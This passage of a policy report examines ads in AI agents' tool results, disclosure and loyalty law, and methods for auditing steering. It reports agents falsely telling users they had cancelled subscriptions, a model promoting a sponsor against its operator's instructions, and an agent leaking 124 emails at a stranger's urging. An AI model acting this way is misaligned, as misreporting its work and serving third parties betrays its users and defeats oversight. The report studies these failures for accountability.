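These counts are a lower bound. A further 159,724 addresses required a login, so only their users can see any ads they serve. The two largest directories blocked the researchers' crawler. On the open servers, fewer than half of the tools that were safe to call returned a usable result. After accounting for ads they had probably missed on servers they only sampled, Pouryousef and colleagues estimated that about 496 of 87,958 servers return ads, more than twice the 226 they had confirmed.

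A result counted as an ad only if it had a sponsored label, an affiliate link or a statement by the server owner. This definition leaves out unmarked payment for ranking, such as when a booking site moves a hotel up the list in return for a higher commission.

The study also counted servers, not requests. One popular shopping server with ads could affect more people than thousands of servers that nobody uses, so the 0.57% figure is a poor measure of how often a typical agent reads an ad. The finding that owners insert most of the ads is also somewhat uncertain, because an owner's links are the easiest to trace and the researchers could not identify the source of 42% of the ads they tried to attribute.

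### Why a label may never reach the user

Advertising rules in the United States and the European Union assume that a person sees an ad together with its label. In a tool result, the label is one more piece of text in the model's context, and it can disappear at two points.

The first is the server. Pouryousef and colleagues checked 6,499 ads for five kinds of information:

| Information | Share of ads that included it |
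|---|---|
| Name of the advertiser | 30.0% |
| The commercial relationship | 28.7% |
| An explicit sponsored label | 9.3% |
| Separation from ordinary results | 6.5% |
| Why this ad was selected | 5.5% |

More than two in five ads had none of the five. Even if the model passed on every label it received, the user would see a label on fewer than one in ten ads.

The links didn't make up for this, because 64.9% of them hid their destination, usually by leading first to an address on the server owner's own website. An agent that recommends such a link may not know which shop it leads to. Ordinary ad blockers would not help much either. EasyList, a widely used list of advertising addresses, matched only 4.5% of the ad links, since blocking the rest would often mean blocking the server itself or a normal shop.

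The label can also be lost when the model writes its answer. A model that reads "[Sponsored] Hotel Miradouro, 165 euros" can write "Hotel Miradouro is a good choice at 165 euros". Nobody has yet measured how often this happens with real ads from tool results. Wu and colleagues' models often left out the sponsorship, but they had instructions to favour the sponsor, unlike a model reading an ordinary search result. Pouryousef and colleagues suggest measuring how often the label is lost by replaying the results they collected through real assistants.

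Server owners have little reason to fix the first problem on their own. Most models in the earlier experiments avoided options with a "Sponsored" label, so an owner who labels ads would expect fewer recommendations than a competitor who doesn't.

### A label that software can display

Pouryousef and colleagues propose to take the label out of the model's hands. Every paid item in a tool result would carry a set of structured fields, and the assistant's software would show them next to the item whatever the model wrote. For a paid hotel in the Lisbon search, the fields could look like this:

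| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Sponsored | Yes |
| Advertiser | A hotel chain |
| Reason for selection | The user asked for a central room under 200 euros |
| Commercial relationship | The server owner earns 8% of the booking |
| Link destination | The chain's own booking page |

The proposal places these fields in MCP because the protocol is the only thing all the servers share. A standard that only ad networks adopted would not cover server owners who insert their own ads. Existing ads give some support for the format. Those that already used structured fields contained three of the five kinds of information on average, compared with about one for ads labeled in the text. Part of that difference is automatic, since a structured field separates the ad from other results by design.

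Software could also catch some false declarations. If an item is declared unpaid but its link contains an affiliate code, the assistant can warn the user or a directory can remove the server. This check fails when a hotel pays the server's owner a flat monthly fee for the top position, because the fee doesn't show up in the link.

The fields would work well for a user who compares five hotels on a screen. An agent that books a room on its own would have to show them when it asks the user to approve the purchase, or follow a rule the user set beforehand, such as never choosing a sponsored room unless it is also the cheapest. The fields also describe only the hotels in the result, so they would not reveal that an advertiser had paid the server owner to leave a competitor out.

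## Legal duties: disclosure, fair ranking and loyalty

Few server owners will adopt the structured labels proposed for tool results unless the law makes everyone do it. American and European laws already restrict hidden advertising and skewed rankings, but each law covers only part of the chain:

| Rule | Whom it binds | A tool registry | A tool server | If a machine reads the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
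| US: FTC Act, Section 5 | Nearly every business | Covered if it misleads consumers | Covered if it misleads consumers | The disclosure still has to reach a person |
| EU: Digital Services Act, Article 26 | Online platforms, except small ones | Probably covered if large enough | Covered only if it publishes other people's listings | Unclear |
| EU: ranking transparency rules | Marketplaces, comparison sites, search engines | Unclear if its customers are developers | Covered if consumers search it for several sellers' products | Unclear |
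| EU: Digital Markets Act, Article 6(5) | "Gatekeepers" that the Commission has designated | Only a gatekeeper's | Only a gatekeeper's | Makes no difference |

### American rules on hidden advertising

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. In a 2015 policy statement, the FTC said that an ad can be deceptive if people can't tell it is an ad, even when every claim in it is true. Under the FTC's Endorsement Guides, anyone who recommends a product should disclose connections, such as commissions, that could affect how much weight people give the recommendation. The disclosure must be easy for ordinary consumers to notice and understand.

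These documents only interpret Section 5, but companies have paid settlements for ignoring the principle behind them. LendEDU, a website that compared student loans, called its rankings objective while lenders paid for higher positions. In 2020 its operators agreed to pay $350,000 to settle the FTC's case. A tool directory that secretly sold positions in a supposedly neutral list would run a similar legal risk.

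In 2013 the FTC told search engines that if they read results aloud, they should read the ad disclosures aloud too. By the same reasoning, an ad label inside a tool result is not enough unless the user sees or hears it.

It is less clear who breaks the law when a model drops a server owner's ad label from its answer. The server owner supplied the label and the assistant's company received no payment, so each can argue that it deceived nobody. The user has still read an unlabelled ad. No published FTC case appears to settle the question.

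Recent statements suggest that the FTC would look first at the company running the agent. FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson said businesses using AI agents can't abdicate responsibility when something goes wrong, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026). In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan likewise concludes that consumer protection liability covers what autonomous agents do.

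The FTC went further in July 2026 with its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). It proposed that a company could be deceiving consumers if it steers an AI system's output against their reasonable expectations. The FTC was mainly concerned with ideological steering and with state laws such as Colorado's. But Data Privacy and Security Insider's *FTC Frames AI Output Steering as a Potential Section 5 Risk* (2026) describes the concern as secret steering towards undisclosed objectives, and earning a commission is one such objective.

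A company could avoid the problem by truthfully telling users what its system is designed to achieve. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* explains that this disclosure would have to be more prominent the further the system departs from what users expect. The law firm also stresses that the FTC's proposed statement creates no new obligations.

According to Genasci Smith and colleagues, the FTC has so far brought AI cases over exaggerated marketing, such as DoNotPay's claims about its AI lawyer, and not over conflicts of interest. They suggest that the ban on unfair practices could cover those conflicts too. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Hidden steering fits this definition well, because consumers can't avoid a loss they can't see, and a loss of 30 euros per booking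 becomes substantial across 100,000 bookings.

### European rules on ads and rankings

Article 26 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms to mark each ad clearly and name both the advertiser and whoever paid for it. They must also explain the main criteria for showing that ad to that person. The Act defines an online platform as a service that stores information supplied by others and makes it public. This includes a marketplace that lists other companies' tools, but not a server that returns only its owner's content.

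Companies with fewer than 50 employees and no more than 10 million euros in annual turnover or assets are generally exempt. This probably exempts many of the small directories that sell badges and banners. The older E-Commerce Directive still requires companies of any size to make commercial messages clearly identifiable.

Article 26 also requires that recipients be able to recognise an ad in real time, which presupposes that someone is looking at it. An agent that books a room overnight shows its user nothing in real time. However, the Act requires the Commission to support voluntary standards for marking ads, which could include labels that software can read.

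Since 2022, EU consumer law has also banned search results that hide payments for a higher position. A higher commission counts as payment if it buys a better rank, so the ban covers arrangements like Booking.com's Preferred Partner Program. The text refers to a consumer's search query, but a court could well decide that a query from Claude qualifies, since Claude sends it on the user's behalf.

Marketplaces must also explain the main factors behind their rankings to consumers. A separate regulation gives sellers a similar right, though the Commission proposed repealing it in November 2025. These rules lead to general explanations, such as Booking.com's *How we work* page, which help people understand the site but don't show why a particular hotel ranked first for a given request.

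The Digital Markets Act, like the airline rules of 1984, regulates the ranking itself rather than how results are labelled. Article 6(5) forbids gatekeepers, which include Alphabet, Amazon, Apple and Booking, from ranking their own products above similar ones from competitors. The Act's definition of ranking applies "irrespective of whether only one result is presented or communicated", which suits an agent that returns a single recommendation.

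This ban covers only a gatekeeper's own products, so it doesn't stop an outside hotel from paying for promotion. It also applies only to services that the Commission has designated. The law lists virtual assistants as a type of service the Commission can designate, but it doesn't list tool registries as a separate type.

### What loyalty adds

Disclosure law lets a company promote whatever pays best, as long as it says so clearly. A duty of loyalty restricts what the company may promote. Suppose the Lisbon user hires a human travel agent, who secretly accepts 40 euros from hotel B. Under US agency law, the travel agent has breached a duty even if hotel B is excellent.

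Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, summarise what the law expects of someone who acts for a client. Such an agent must:

- act only for the client and take no secret profit
- keep the client's information confidential
- tell the client whatever the client would want to know
- act with competence and care
- follow the client's lawful instructions.

The client can claim both compensation for losses and the secret profit. The travel agent could have kept the 40 euros by telling the user about it and getting their consent.

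Repayment alone is a weak deterrent when steering is hard to detect. Suppose hotel A pays a travel agent a commission of 14.40 euros and hotel B pays 40. If the agent only has to hand over the 40 euros to clients who find out, steering them to B still earns more on average unless more than 64% of them do. Human agents also risk their licence and reputation, and a single 40-euro commission is rarely worth that risk.

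Software can't owe such a duty. Genasci Smith and colleagues explain that the law treats a program as its user's instrument, and that a program has no assets to pay a judgment. Cheong and colleagues add that liability disciplines people because they can lose money, reputation or freedom, whereas a model has nothing to lose. A model can also act disloyally without a motive. In one incident they cite, an AI agent disclosed 124 emails containing bank details and medical records because someone other than its owner said the request was urgent.

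The law could instead hold the company behind the software to the duty. According to Genasci Smith and colleagues, courts probably won't do this without new legislation, because agency law requires the client to control the agent's actions directly. A user has little control over how a company trains and runs its model.

A British case shows how hard it is to establish a duty of loyalty after the fact. Car dealers had arranged loans for their customers while taking commissions from the lenders. In August 2025 the UK Supreme Court ruled that the dealers owed their customers no such duty, because they were pursuing their own commercial interests and had never undertaken to put customers first. One customer still won under consumer credit law, partly because the undisclosed commission equalled 55% of the charges on his loan. A company that advertises an assistant as working for its user would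 find it harder to make the dealers' argument.

A duty created by statute still applies when a firm uses software. US investment advisers owe their clients loyalty under a 1940 law, whether a person or a program picks the investments. Charles Schwab's automated adviser charged no advisory fee but kept part of each portfolio in cash, which Schwab's own bank lent out at a profit. Regulators found that Schwab had misled clients about why they held so much cash, and in 2022 it agreed to pay $187 million. Schwab's automated adviser resembles a free AI assistant that earns its money from what it recommends.

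### From information fiduciaries to agents

Proposals to impose similar duties on technology companies predate AI agents. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), the law professor Jack Balkin compared online companies to doctors and lawyers. People give all of them sensitive information, depend on their expertise and can't check what they do. Balkin argued that the law could therefore restrict how online companies use people's data without violating free speech, just as it already restricts how doctors use patients' information.

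These duties would be lighter than a doctor's. A company could still earn money from data and advertising, but it couldn't invite people's trust and then use their data against them. In an example similar to the Lisbon request, Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain argued that a navigation app shouldn't accept payment from a pancake restaurant to send a driver past it.

Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, and David Pozen criticised the idea in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). Directors of US corporations already owe loyalty to the corporation and its shareholders. If a company makes its money by holding users' attention and selling it to advertisers, it can't put users first without giving up its business. A doctor may occasionally face a conflict of interest, but such a company earns its income from one. Khan and Pozen also feared that a vague duty would make dominant platforms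 look trustworthy and distract from stronger measures, such as antitrust law.

Balkin replied in 2020 that directors serve shareholders within the limits of the law, so a legal duty to users would become one of those limits. Andrew Tuch similarly pointed out in 2021 that banks and asset managers have shareholders too, and many still owe fiduciary duties to their clients.

These replies answer the legal objection better than the economic one. A company can owe two duties at once, but if breaching one is consistently profitable, a regulator has to keep monitoring it. Changing how the company makes money may work better than adding a duty that conflicts with its business model.

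Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog developed a broader version in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021). They would forbid companies to use data or design products in ways that conflict with the best interests of people who trust them. To make this less vague, they later proposed specific rules for activities such as collecting data, personalising a service and influencing users.

Cheong and colleagues say that this debate remained largely academic, partly because agency law fits platforms poorly. A social network serves many users with conflicting interests and rarely carries out a task for any of them. An AI agent carries out a task for one person, so the comparison with a human agent is much stronger.

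### The Stanford proposal

In August 2026, Genasci Smith and colleagues, who wrote for Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, proposed a duty of loyalty for both the company that trains a model and the company that deploys the agent. It would include at least four obligations:

1. Disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent, such as referral fees and revenue sharing.
2. Don't let the agent steer users towards the company's own products or partners in ways that materially undermine the users' interests.
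3. Use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to other uses.
4. Get the user's explicit consent before certain high-stakes actions.

They don't think disclosure is enough by itself. It helps only if users have the time, attention and skill to evaluate it, and an alternative if they dislike what they read. Users may never see the hotels an agent rejected, and the agent may book without asking for approval. Stocker and Lehr also think that transparency solves only part of the problem, because the people behind an agent would still want different things.

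Because of the word "materially", the duty might not cover slight steering. Steering the agent to hotel B, which costs the user 30 euros, would probably count, but steering it to hotel C, which costs the user 2 euros, might not.

The proposed duty is deliberately narrow. It would apply only when an agent acts with authority a user has delegated to it, and only within the delegated task. Genasci Smith and colleagues would start with regulated sectors such as healthcare and finance. Starting there would leave out the Lisbon request, although one of their examples of disloyalty is a travel agent that books an expensive affiliated hotel without mentioning cheaper, better-reviewed ones.

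Requiring delegation helps separate agents from salespeople. Walmart's chief executive says that shoppers who use its assistant, Sparky, spend roughly 35% more than others (Owens and Law, 2026, *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman*). That doesn't prove Sparky steers them, since people with long shopping lists may be more likely to use an assistant. Customers also know that Sparky belongs to Walmart, just as they know that a shop's salesperson works for the shop. Alexa for Shopping is a better candidate for the duty when a user asks it to buy something from another shop.

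Private lawsuits would rarely enforce the duty, because users don't see the breach and each loses little. Genasci Smith and colleagues therefore also want companies to report harmful incidents to the FTC. Reporting would work when an agent deletes someone's emails, but less well when an agent quietly books a hotel from one of the company's business partners, because the company would have to report a breach that nobody else had noticed.

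### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, released a draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* in June 2026 and introduced it in the U.S. Senate as S. 5051 on 21 July. The bill went to the Commerce Committee. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* calls it the first draft federal law to deal with the power of agentic AI.

The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, unless it becomes law first. Its supporters may get another chance in the next Congress. The Associated Press article *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) reports that Senate Democrats are debating how to establish AI rules quickly in that session.

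The June 2026 draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, from Senator Warner's office, would require platforms with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers to admit users' agents on fair terms. In return, an agent could not benefit itself to the user's detriment, cause the user foreseeable harm, or go against the user's directions or reasonable expectations. It also could not use the user's data for advertising. It would have to act with ordinary prudence and keep records of its actions, which the user could ask to see.

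Users could not waive these duties by accepting terms of service. The FTC would enforce the duties and treat each affected user as a separate violation. Civil penalties under such FTC rules can exceed $50,000 per violation. With a penalty of that size, steering one booking to gain 25.60 euros would be profitable only if the chance of a penalty were below about 1 in 2,000. Actual penalties are usually far lower, because courts must consider factors such as the company's culpability and ability to pay.

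Senator Warner's office (2026) says in its summary that agents would have a duty of loyalty, but the draft doesn't use the word "loyalty". It bans conduct that benefits "the custodial user agent", meaning the software, so a company could argue that the ban doesn't cover commissions because they benefit the company, not the software. The clause on reasonable expectations would probably defeat that argument, because few users expect their agent to serve a hotel's interests. But the draft doesn't require the company to tell users about commissions.

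The draft would do even less about the shortlist. It would give an agent access to a platform on the same terms as a human user, so the agent would get the same ranking with the same paid positions. The agent's records would show what it did with the ten hotels it received, but not which hotels the platform left out.

Under one clause, however, an agent could pass its authority to another company's AI system only with the user's specific permission, and that system would then owe the same duties. The clause would cover a separate booking agent that pays for the room. It probably wouldn't cover a server that only answers a search query, because the user's agent gives that server no authority.

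The draft also lets independent bodies certify agents, and certified agents would be presumed to comply. It would bar a certifier from getting most of its revenue from any single agent provider or large platform. But a certifier could still get 10% of its revenue from each of ten such companies, which would give it an incentive not to offend any of them.

Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, notes that the bill doesn't say who bears the loss when an agent makes a mistake or a seller manipulates it. The firm also expects disputes over where legitimate persuasion of an agent ends and interference begins. Under the bill, the National Institute of Standards and Technology would identify or develop technical standards for giving agents limited, revocable permission (DLA Piper, 2026). Genasci Smith and colleagues object that the draft wouldn't require companies to adopt them.

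Neither the EU nor the UK appears to have proposed a comparable duty of loyalty for agents. The European Commission has been preparing a Digital Fairness Act against manipulative online design and consulted on it in 2025. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, due to apply from 9 December 2026, covers defective software, but only for harm such as injury, property damage and lost data, not for overpaying for a hotel room. Since April 2025, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies up to 10% of their global turnover for misleading consumers, without going to court first.

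### Who in the chain should owe the duty

A registry is a poor candidate for a duty of loyalty. It has no relationship with the Lisbon user, and it serves people with conflicting interests. The ranking that suits someone who wants the cheapest hotel search may not suit someone who wants the most reliable one. Sellers' own agents are even less suitable. A hotel's agent negotiates for the hotel, and Owens and Law note that an estate agent can't represent both the buyer and the seller.

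Legislators could put the duty on the assistant's company, on every company in the chain, or on none of them. The choice would matter in cases like these:

| What happens | Duty on the assistant's company | Duty on every layer | No new duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant favours a hotel that pays its company | Breach | Breach | Illegal if deceptive or unfair |
| A booking site hides hotel A because it pays less | Breach only if the assistant should have checked elsewhere | Breach by the booking site | EU ranking rules may apply |
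| A registry secretly sells its top position | Breach only if the assistant should have noticed | Breach, but towards users the registry can't identify | Illegal if it misleads consumers |
| A model promotes a sponsor although its operator told it to serve the user | Breach by the operator | The operator and the model's developer can blame each other | Hard to prove deception |

The main duty should fall on the company that provides the assistant, because it deals with the user, chooses the suppliers and can compare their results. But even a loyal company can't act on information it never receives, so the duty must also include a standard for how thoroughly the company should search.

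As a rough test of whether someone took enough care, American courts often ask whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it would prevent, multiplied by the chance of that harm. Suppose that for one request in 25, the shortlist omits a room worth 25 euros more to the user than the best one listed, and that a second search would always find it. The second search is worth 1 euro per request on average, so a careful agent should run it if it costs 5 cents.

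Liability would also give the assistant's company a reason to demand honesty from its suppliers. OpenAI and Anthropic already set rules for the tools they list, and they could require every tool to declare its commissions. The operator of a small search server would comply, but a dominant booking site could refuse, because the assistant's company might have more to lose if the site withdrew.

Companies lower in the chain therefore need legal obligations too, but different ones. The law could require a registry or booking site to describe its listings accurately, declare payments in a form that software can read, and disclose when payment affects which options it leaves out. The company could do this without knowing anything about the user. Cheong and colleagues point to existing laws that divide responsibilities in a similar way. US investment law coordinates the duties of advisers, brokers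 and the custodians who hold clients' assets, and the EU's AI Act gives different obligations to the companies that provide, deploy and distribute an AI system.

It is harder to say what the model's developer is responsible for. In the experiments by Wu and colleagues, GPT-5.1 often promoted the sponsor even when instructed to serve only the customer. The operator didn't train the model, but it could have tested it and chosen another. Cheong and colleagues warn that an outsider usually can't tell whether such behaviour comes from poor testing, a risk the company knowingly accepted or a deliberate trade-off. One remedy they discuss is to shift the burden of proof to the company that holds the evidence. After a suspicious hotel booking, for example, the company would have to show that the commission hadn't affected the choice.

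An agent's duty of loyalty to its user would have to leave room for developers' rules against helping with serious harm. As Cheong and colleagues note, an agent that ignored its developer's safety rules whenever they got in its user's way would be dangerous.

### The case against a duty of loyalty

Complying with a duty of loyalty would cost money, which would burden small companies most. Warner's draft counts even a person who runs an agent for their own use as a provider, who must register with the FTC before the agent can use a platform's official interface. Registration may take only a short form, but regulating conflicts of interest makes little sense when the provider and the user are the same person.

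The duty is also vague. Owens and Law expect a loyal travel agent to find the cheapest flight that meets the user's criteria, but users don't always say they would pay 20 euros more to avoid a 5 a.m. departure. A company that fears lawsuits might have its agent show 40 flights and leave the choice to the user, which defeats the purpose of delegating.

A narrower duty not to let payments influence the choice would avoid much of this, because a court could enforce it without deciding which hotel was best. Owens and Law argue that if companies understand their models too poorly to make them loyal, that is a reason not to deploy them. This goes too far for ordinary mistakes, which human agents also make. It is more persuasive for payments, because a company knows which hotels pay it even if it can't explain every choice its model makes.

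The evidence from financial advice is mixed. *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice*, by Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi, compares sales of annuities, a retirement product, across US states with different legal duties for brokers. It finds that a fiduciary duty raised investors' risk-adjusted returns by about a quarter of a percentage point. Britain banned commissions for most retail investment advice from the end of 2012. An official review in 2016 found that professional advice was often too expensive for people with small sums to invest. That problem may be smaller for AI agents, because an extra hour of human advice costs far more than an extra search by a model.

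Some free services could still disappear. Davis Wright Tremaine expects the duties in Warner's bill to push companies away from behavioural advertising and towards subscriptions or flat fees. ChatGPT's ads now bring in about a dollar per user per year, so replacing that income would be cheap. It would be much harder if OpenAI meets its 2030 ad revenue target, particularly for users in poorer countries.

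The Stanford proposal would restrict advertising less than Warner's draft would. Under the proposal, an assistant could show labelled ads beside its answers and, with the user's informed consent, use the conversation to choose them, as long as the ads didn't influence what the agent booked. Warner's draft bans using data for advertising even with consent, so a free-to-use agent could show the Lisbon user an ad only if it chose the ad without using anything the user had told it.

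## How to audit an intermediary

A ban on letting payments influence an agent's choices works only if someone can show that a payment influenced one. The usual method is a paired test, an experiment that repeats the same request with one feature changed. For hotel searches, an auditor would:

1. Write a fixed set of requests, such as 400 searches with different cities, dates and budgets.
2. Run each request and save the whole result, including the order, labels and links.
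3. Run each request again with one feature changed, such as the sponsor, the order of the list or a hotel's owner.
4. Repeat both versions, close together in time and in random order.
5. Compare how often the agent picks the hotel in each version.

If the changed feature is a payment, the difference in step 5 estimates commercial influence as Qiu and Mei define it.

Results also change without any intervention, so the auditor needs to know how much. When Pouryousef and colleagues repeated queries to ad-serving tools 15 minutes apart, in a new session each time, the ads barely changed. But in Chen and Koudas's data, identical searches on the same day mostly cited different pages, so comparing one search before an intervention with one after it could not have shown whether the intervention had an effect.

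### How many trials it takes

Suppose agents pick a certain hotel 50% of the time, and the auditor wants to know whether sponsorship raises this to 60%. By convention, the auditor accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real rise, which statisticians call 80% power. The number of trials for each version is then

**n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²**

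Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% false-alarm level, and 0.84 corresponds to the 80% power. For rates of 50% and 60%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385 trials per version.

| Rise to detect | Trials per version |
|---|---|
| 50% to 70% | 91 |
| 50% to 60% | 385 |
| 50% to 55% | 1,562 |
| 50% to 51% | about 39,200 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many searches, so the slight steering that users rarely notice is also the most expensive to prove. At 5 cents a search, the last test in the table would still cost only about 3,900 euros, far less than a booking site could earn from steering 100,000 bookings.

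Exact pairs can reduce the number needed. If the agent always made the same choice under the same conditions, the sponsorship would cause every changed choice, and about 77 pairs would be enough. Pairing would not reduce the number at all if the agent's choices were as random as coin tosses.

The trials should also cover many different requests, because repeating the Lisbon request 385 times reveals little about other cities. An auditor who tests 100 hotels that gain nothing from sponsorship should expect about five false alarms, so any hotel flagged in the first round needs a second round of trials.

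### Payment or relevance

Sponsors may get picked more often because they suit the request. To rule this out, the auditor can use two listings that are identical except for the hotel's name and swap the sponsor between them. Suppose the agent picks hotel A 70% of the time when A is the sponsor and 50% of the time when B is. A averages 60% across the two versions, perhaps because its name is better known, and sponsorship adds 10 points when A is the sponsor and subtracts 10 when B is. An auditor who ran only the first version might attribute all 20 points above an even split to sponsorship.

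An auditor can't decide which hotels pay a live booking site higher commission, but two similar hotels could help by tossing a coin each month to decide which one joins the higher-commission programme. Bookings made during a paid month may keep a hotel high in the ranking afterwards, so the auditor should ignore the first days after each switch.

A researcher without access to a ranking system can build a copy of it. *CHO-Bench* (2026) did this to test the context hints that advertisers supply to ChatGPT. It compared rankings with and without hints for one ad, keeping the competing ads and starting orders the same. For ads that had appeared in ChatGPT in the US, the chosen ad ranked first 17.8% of the time without hints and 5.4 to 6 percentage points more often with them.

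Neither the product nor the bid had changed, so a "relevance" score can partly reflect how well an advertiser writes, and an auditor shouldn't treat it as a neutral measure of what the user needs. However, the experiment didn't test what happens when competitors also write hints, and it used stand-in ranking models, so OpenAI's own system may respond differently.

### What each kind of access reveals

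| Access | What it allows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | Changing one feature and comparing the results | Options dropped before the result; steering that depends on a real person's history |
| Volunteers' data | Seeing what real accounts receive | Options dropped before the result; causes, because volunteers differ in many ways at once |
| Ranking logs | Comparing all candidates and their scores before and after each step | Options that were never in the index; why the company chose its ranking weights |
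| Code and contracts | Rerunning the ranking without payments and checking who paid | Sellers that never joined; unwritten deals; preferences a model absorbed in training |

Outside testers often use simulated accounts. *From Scroll to Sale* (2026) used them in two paired studies of TikTok, with software that scrolled the feed, interacted with videos and recorded the ads. One study varied how the accounts engaged with the feed. The other compared cheap phones with expensive ones, using phone price as a proxy for the user's income.

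Volunteers can show how a platform treats people who have used it for years. In 2020, researchers at New York University released Ad Observer, a browser extension that let Facebook users share the political ads they saw. The researchers could see which ads reached which volunteers, but they couldn't change one feature and hold the rest constant.

Neither method directly reveals an option that nobody was shown. To find the missing guesthouse, an auditor needs an independent list of rooms to compare with the booking site's results. Suppose the site lists 40 Lisbon rooms that fit a request, and a search of hotels' own websites finds 30, 24 of which are also on the site. The site has 80% of the second list. If its 40 rooms are also 80% of all suitable rooms, the total is 50. The two lists together contain 46, so about four rooms are on neither.

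Ecologists use this method to count animals. The estimate assumes that a room on one list is no more likely than any other room to be on the second. But big hotels tend to be on every list and small guesthouses on only a few, so the true number of missing rooms is probably higher than the estimate.

Ranking logs would solve the problem for candidates that the system considered and dropped, such as the guesthouse that fell from first to sixth in the earlier example. But Booking.com's logs contain no record of a guesthouse that never signed a contract with it. Even an auditor with all the company's code would need an outside list of guesthouses to measure those omissions.

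### What an audit of ChatGPT's ads found

*The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads* (2026), by Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaé Metaxa, is the first detailed audit of ads in a chatbot. According to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, the researchers created 91 simulated accounts to represent users with different incomes and racial or ethnic backgrounds, based on neighbourhood demographics. The accounts used 335 prompts in more than 127,000 conversations and received 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers, or about one ad per 35 conversations.

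Accounts from lower-income neighbourhoods were more likely to receive ads. Each additional $1,000 in median household income multiplied the odds of an ad by 0.98. This effect compounds, so if accounts from a $100,000 neighbourhood saw ads in 2% of conversations, accounts from a $50,000 neighbourhood would see them in about 5%.

Lurie and colleagues could not determine why. Advertisers may have targeted poorer areas, OpenAI's system may have valued the accounts differently, or the accounts may have had different kinds of conversations. The last explanation is the easiest to test, by giving every account the same prompts in the same order.

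They found no statistically significant relationship between race and ads, but warned that their sample was too small to settle the question. Income and race vary between accounts, so the effective sample size for these comparisons is closer to the 91 accounts than to the 127,000 conversations.

This outside audit also found that ChatGPT's ads were separate from its answers, but it did not establish whether the ads change those answers. Data from the marketing software company SE Ranking are more relevant to that question. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* reports that the advertiser was also a cited source in 3.63% of ChatGPT's ad placements, compared with 11.53% in Google's AI Mode. Neither figure proves that ads influence answers, because a good answer about running shoes may cite a shoe shop whether or not the shop advertises.

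Comparing free accounts with ads switched on and off would be more informative. An auditor could count how often the answers cite companies that advertise on the same prompts. Detecting a rise from 3.6% to 4.6% would take about 6,200 answers in each group. Lurie and colleagues ran 20 times as many conversations as each group would need.

That comparison can't detect a bias that training has built into everyone's answers. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, relays the argument that users can't audit answers without access to OpenAI's training data or fine-tuning process. The argument is largely right for this kind of bias.

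Counts of how often ads appear vary enormously:

- Robinson (2026), in *ChatGPT Shows an Ad in 1 in 8 Responses*, found ads in about 13% of more than 400,000 responses in June. The rate for prompts about games was 6.7%.
- SE Ranking found them on 26% of commercial prompts, according to Search Engine Land.
- In September, the headline figure in Southern (2026), *ChatGPT Ads Appeared In 47% Of Video Gaming Chats, Data Shows*, was 47% for that one category, in data on US desktop users.

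All of these figures can be correct, because the researchers chose different prompts and OpenAI was expanding its ad business. A single percentage is almost useless unless the audit also gives its prompts and dates.

An outsider can also use data like SE Ranking's to check a company's description of its own system. OpenAI describes its ad auction as weighted by relevance, yet 14.35% of the ads were unrelated to the topic of the prompt. The share was 2.6% for prompts about pets, but over half for prompts about relationships and for prompts about news and politics. One prompt about dating apps drew an ad for a clothing retailer. These mismatches may just mean that too few advertisers were bidding on some topics.

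### Testing whether an agent is loyal

Steering works only if the agent goes along with it, so auditors also need to test agents. They audit a platform by varying it while keeping the agent the same, and they audit agents by doing the reverse.

*SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026) simulates a platform where agents book flights, restaurants, apartments and other things for a simulated user, who wants the cheapest option that meets a stated requirement. Each of its 192 booking situations runs once as a control and under nine variants. Each variant changes one feature, for example by adding a "Sponsored" label, a countdown or a form that asks for unnecessary data.

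An agent succeeds only if it books the right option, shares no unnecessary details, asks permission when the user wants it to, stays within its authority and reports truthfully. An agent could meet these conditions by asking the user about everything, so Liu also counts unnecessary questions.

The success rates of the 17 open-weight models (models anyone can download) ranged from 2% to 82%. A simple program with fixed rules succeeded every time without asking an unnecessary question, so the tasks were possible. Models that succeeded more often tended to ask fewer unnecessary questions.

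Moving a more expensive option to the top and labelling it "Sponsored" and "Best match for you" raised its share of bookings only from 11% to 12%. Position and badges had much larger effects in the ACES mock shop. Liu suggests that the user's clear rule and the short list with visible prices may explain the small effect, but didn't vary either factor. The ACES agents also resisted steering better when they had specific instructions.

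Requests for data were far more harmful. When a form had two unnecessary fields marked "recommended", the share of agents that sent an unnecessary detail rose from 2.4% to 58%.

One result shows why auditors need more than an overall success score. Some checkout pages had an optional extra preselected. Among bookings where the user didn't want the extra, the share that included it rose from zero to 11.3%. Among bookings where the user wanted it, the share that omitted it fell from 40% to 22%. These effects cancelled out, so an auditor who looked only at overall success would have concluded that preselection had no effect.

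The agent's own report is also poor evidence, so an auditor has to check the platform's records. In a set of cancellation tasks, the platform tried to talk agents out of ending a subscription. In 184 of the 440 runs where agents failed to cancel, they told the user they had succeeded.

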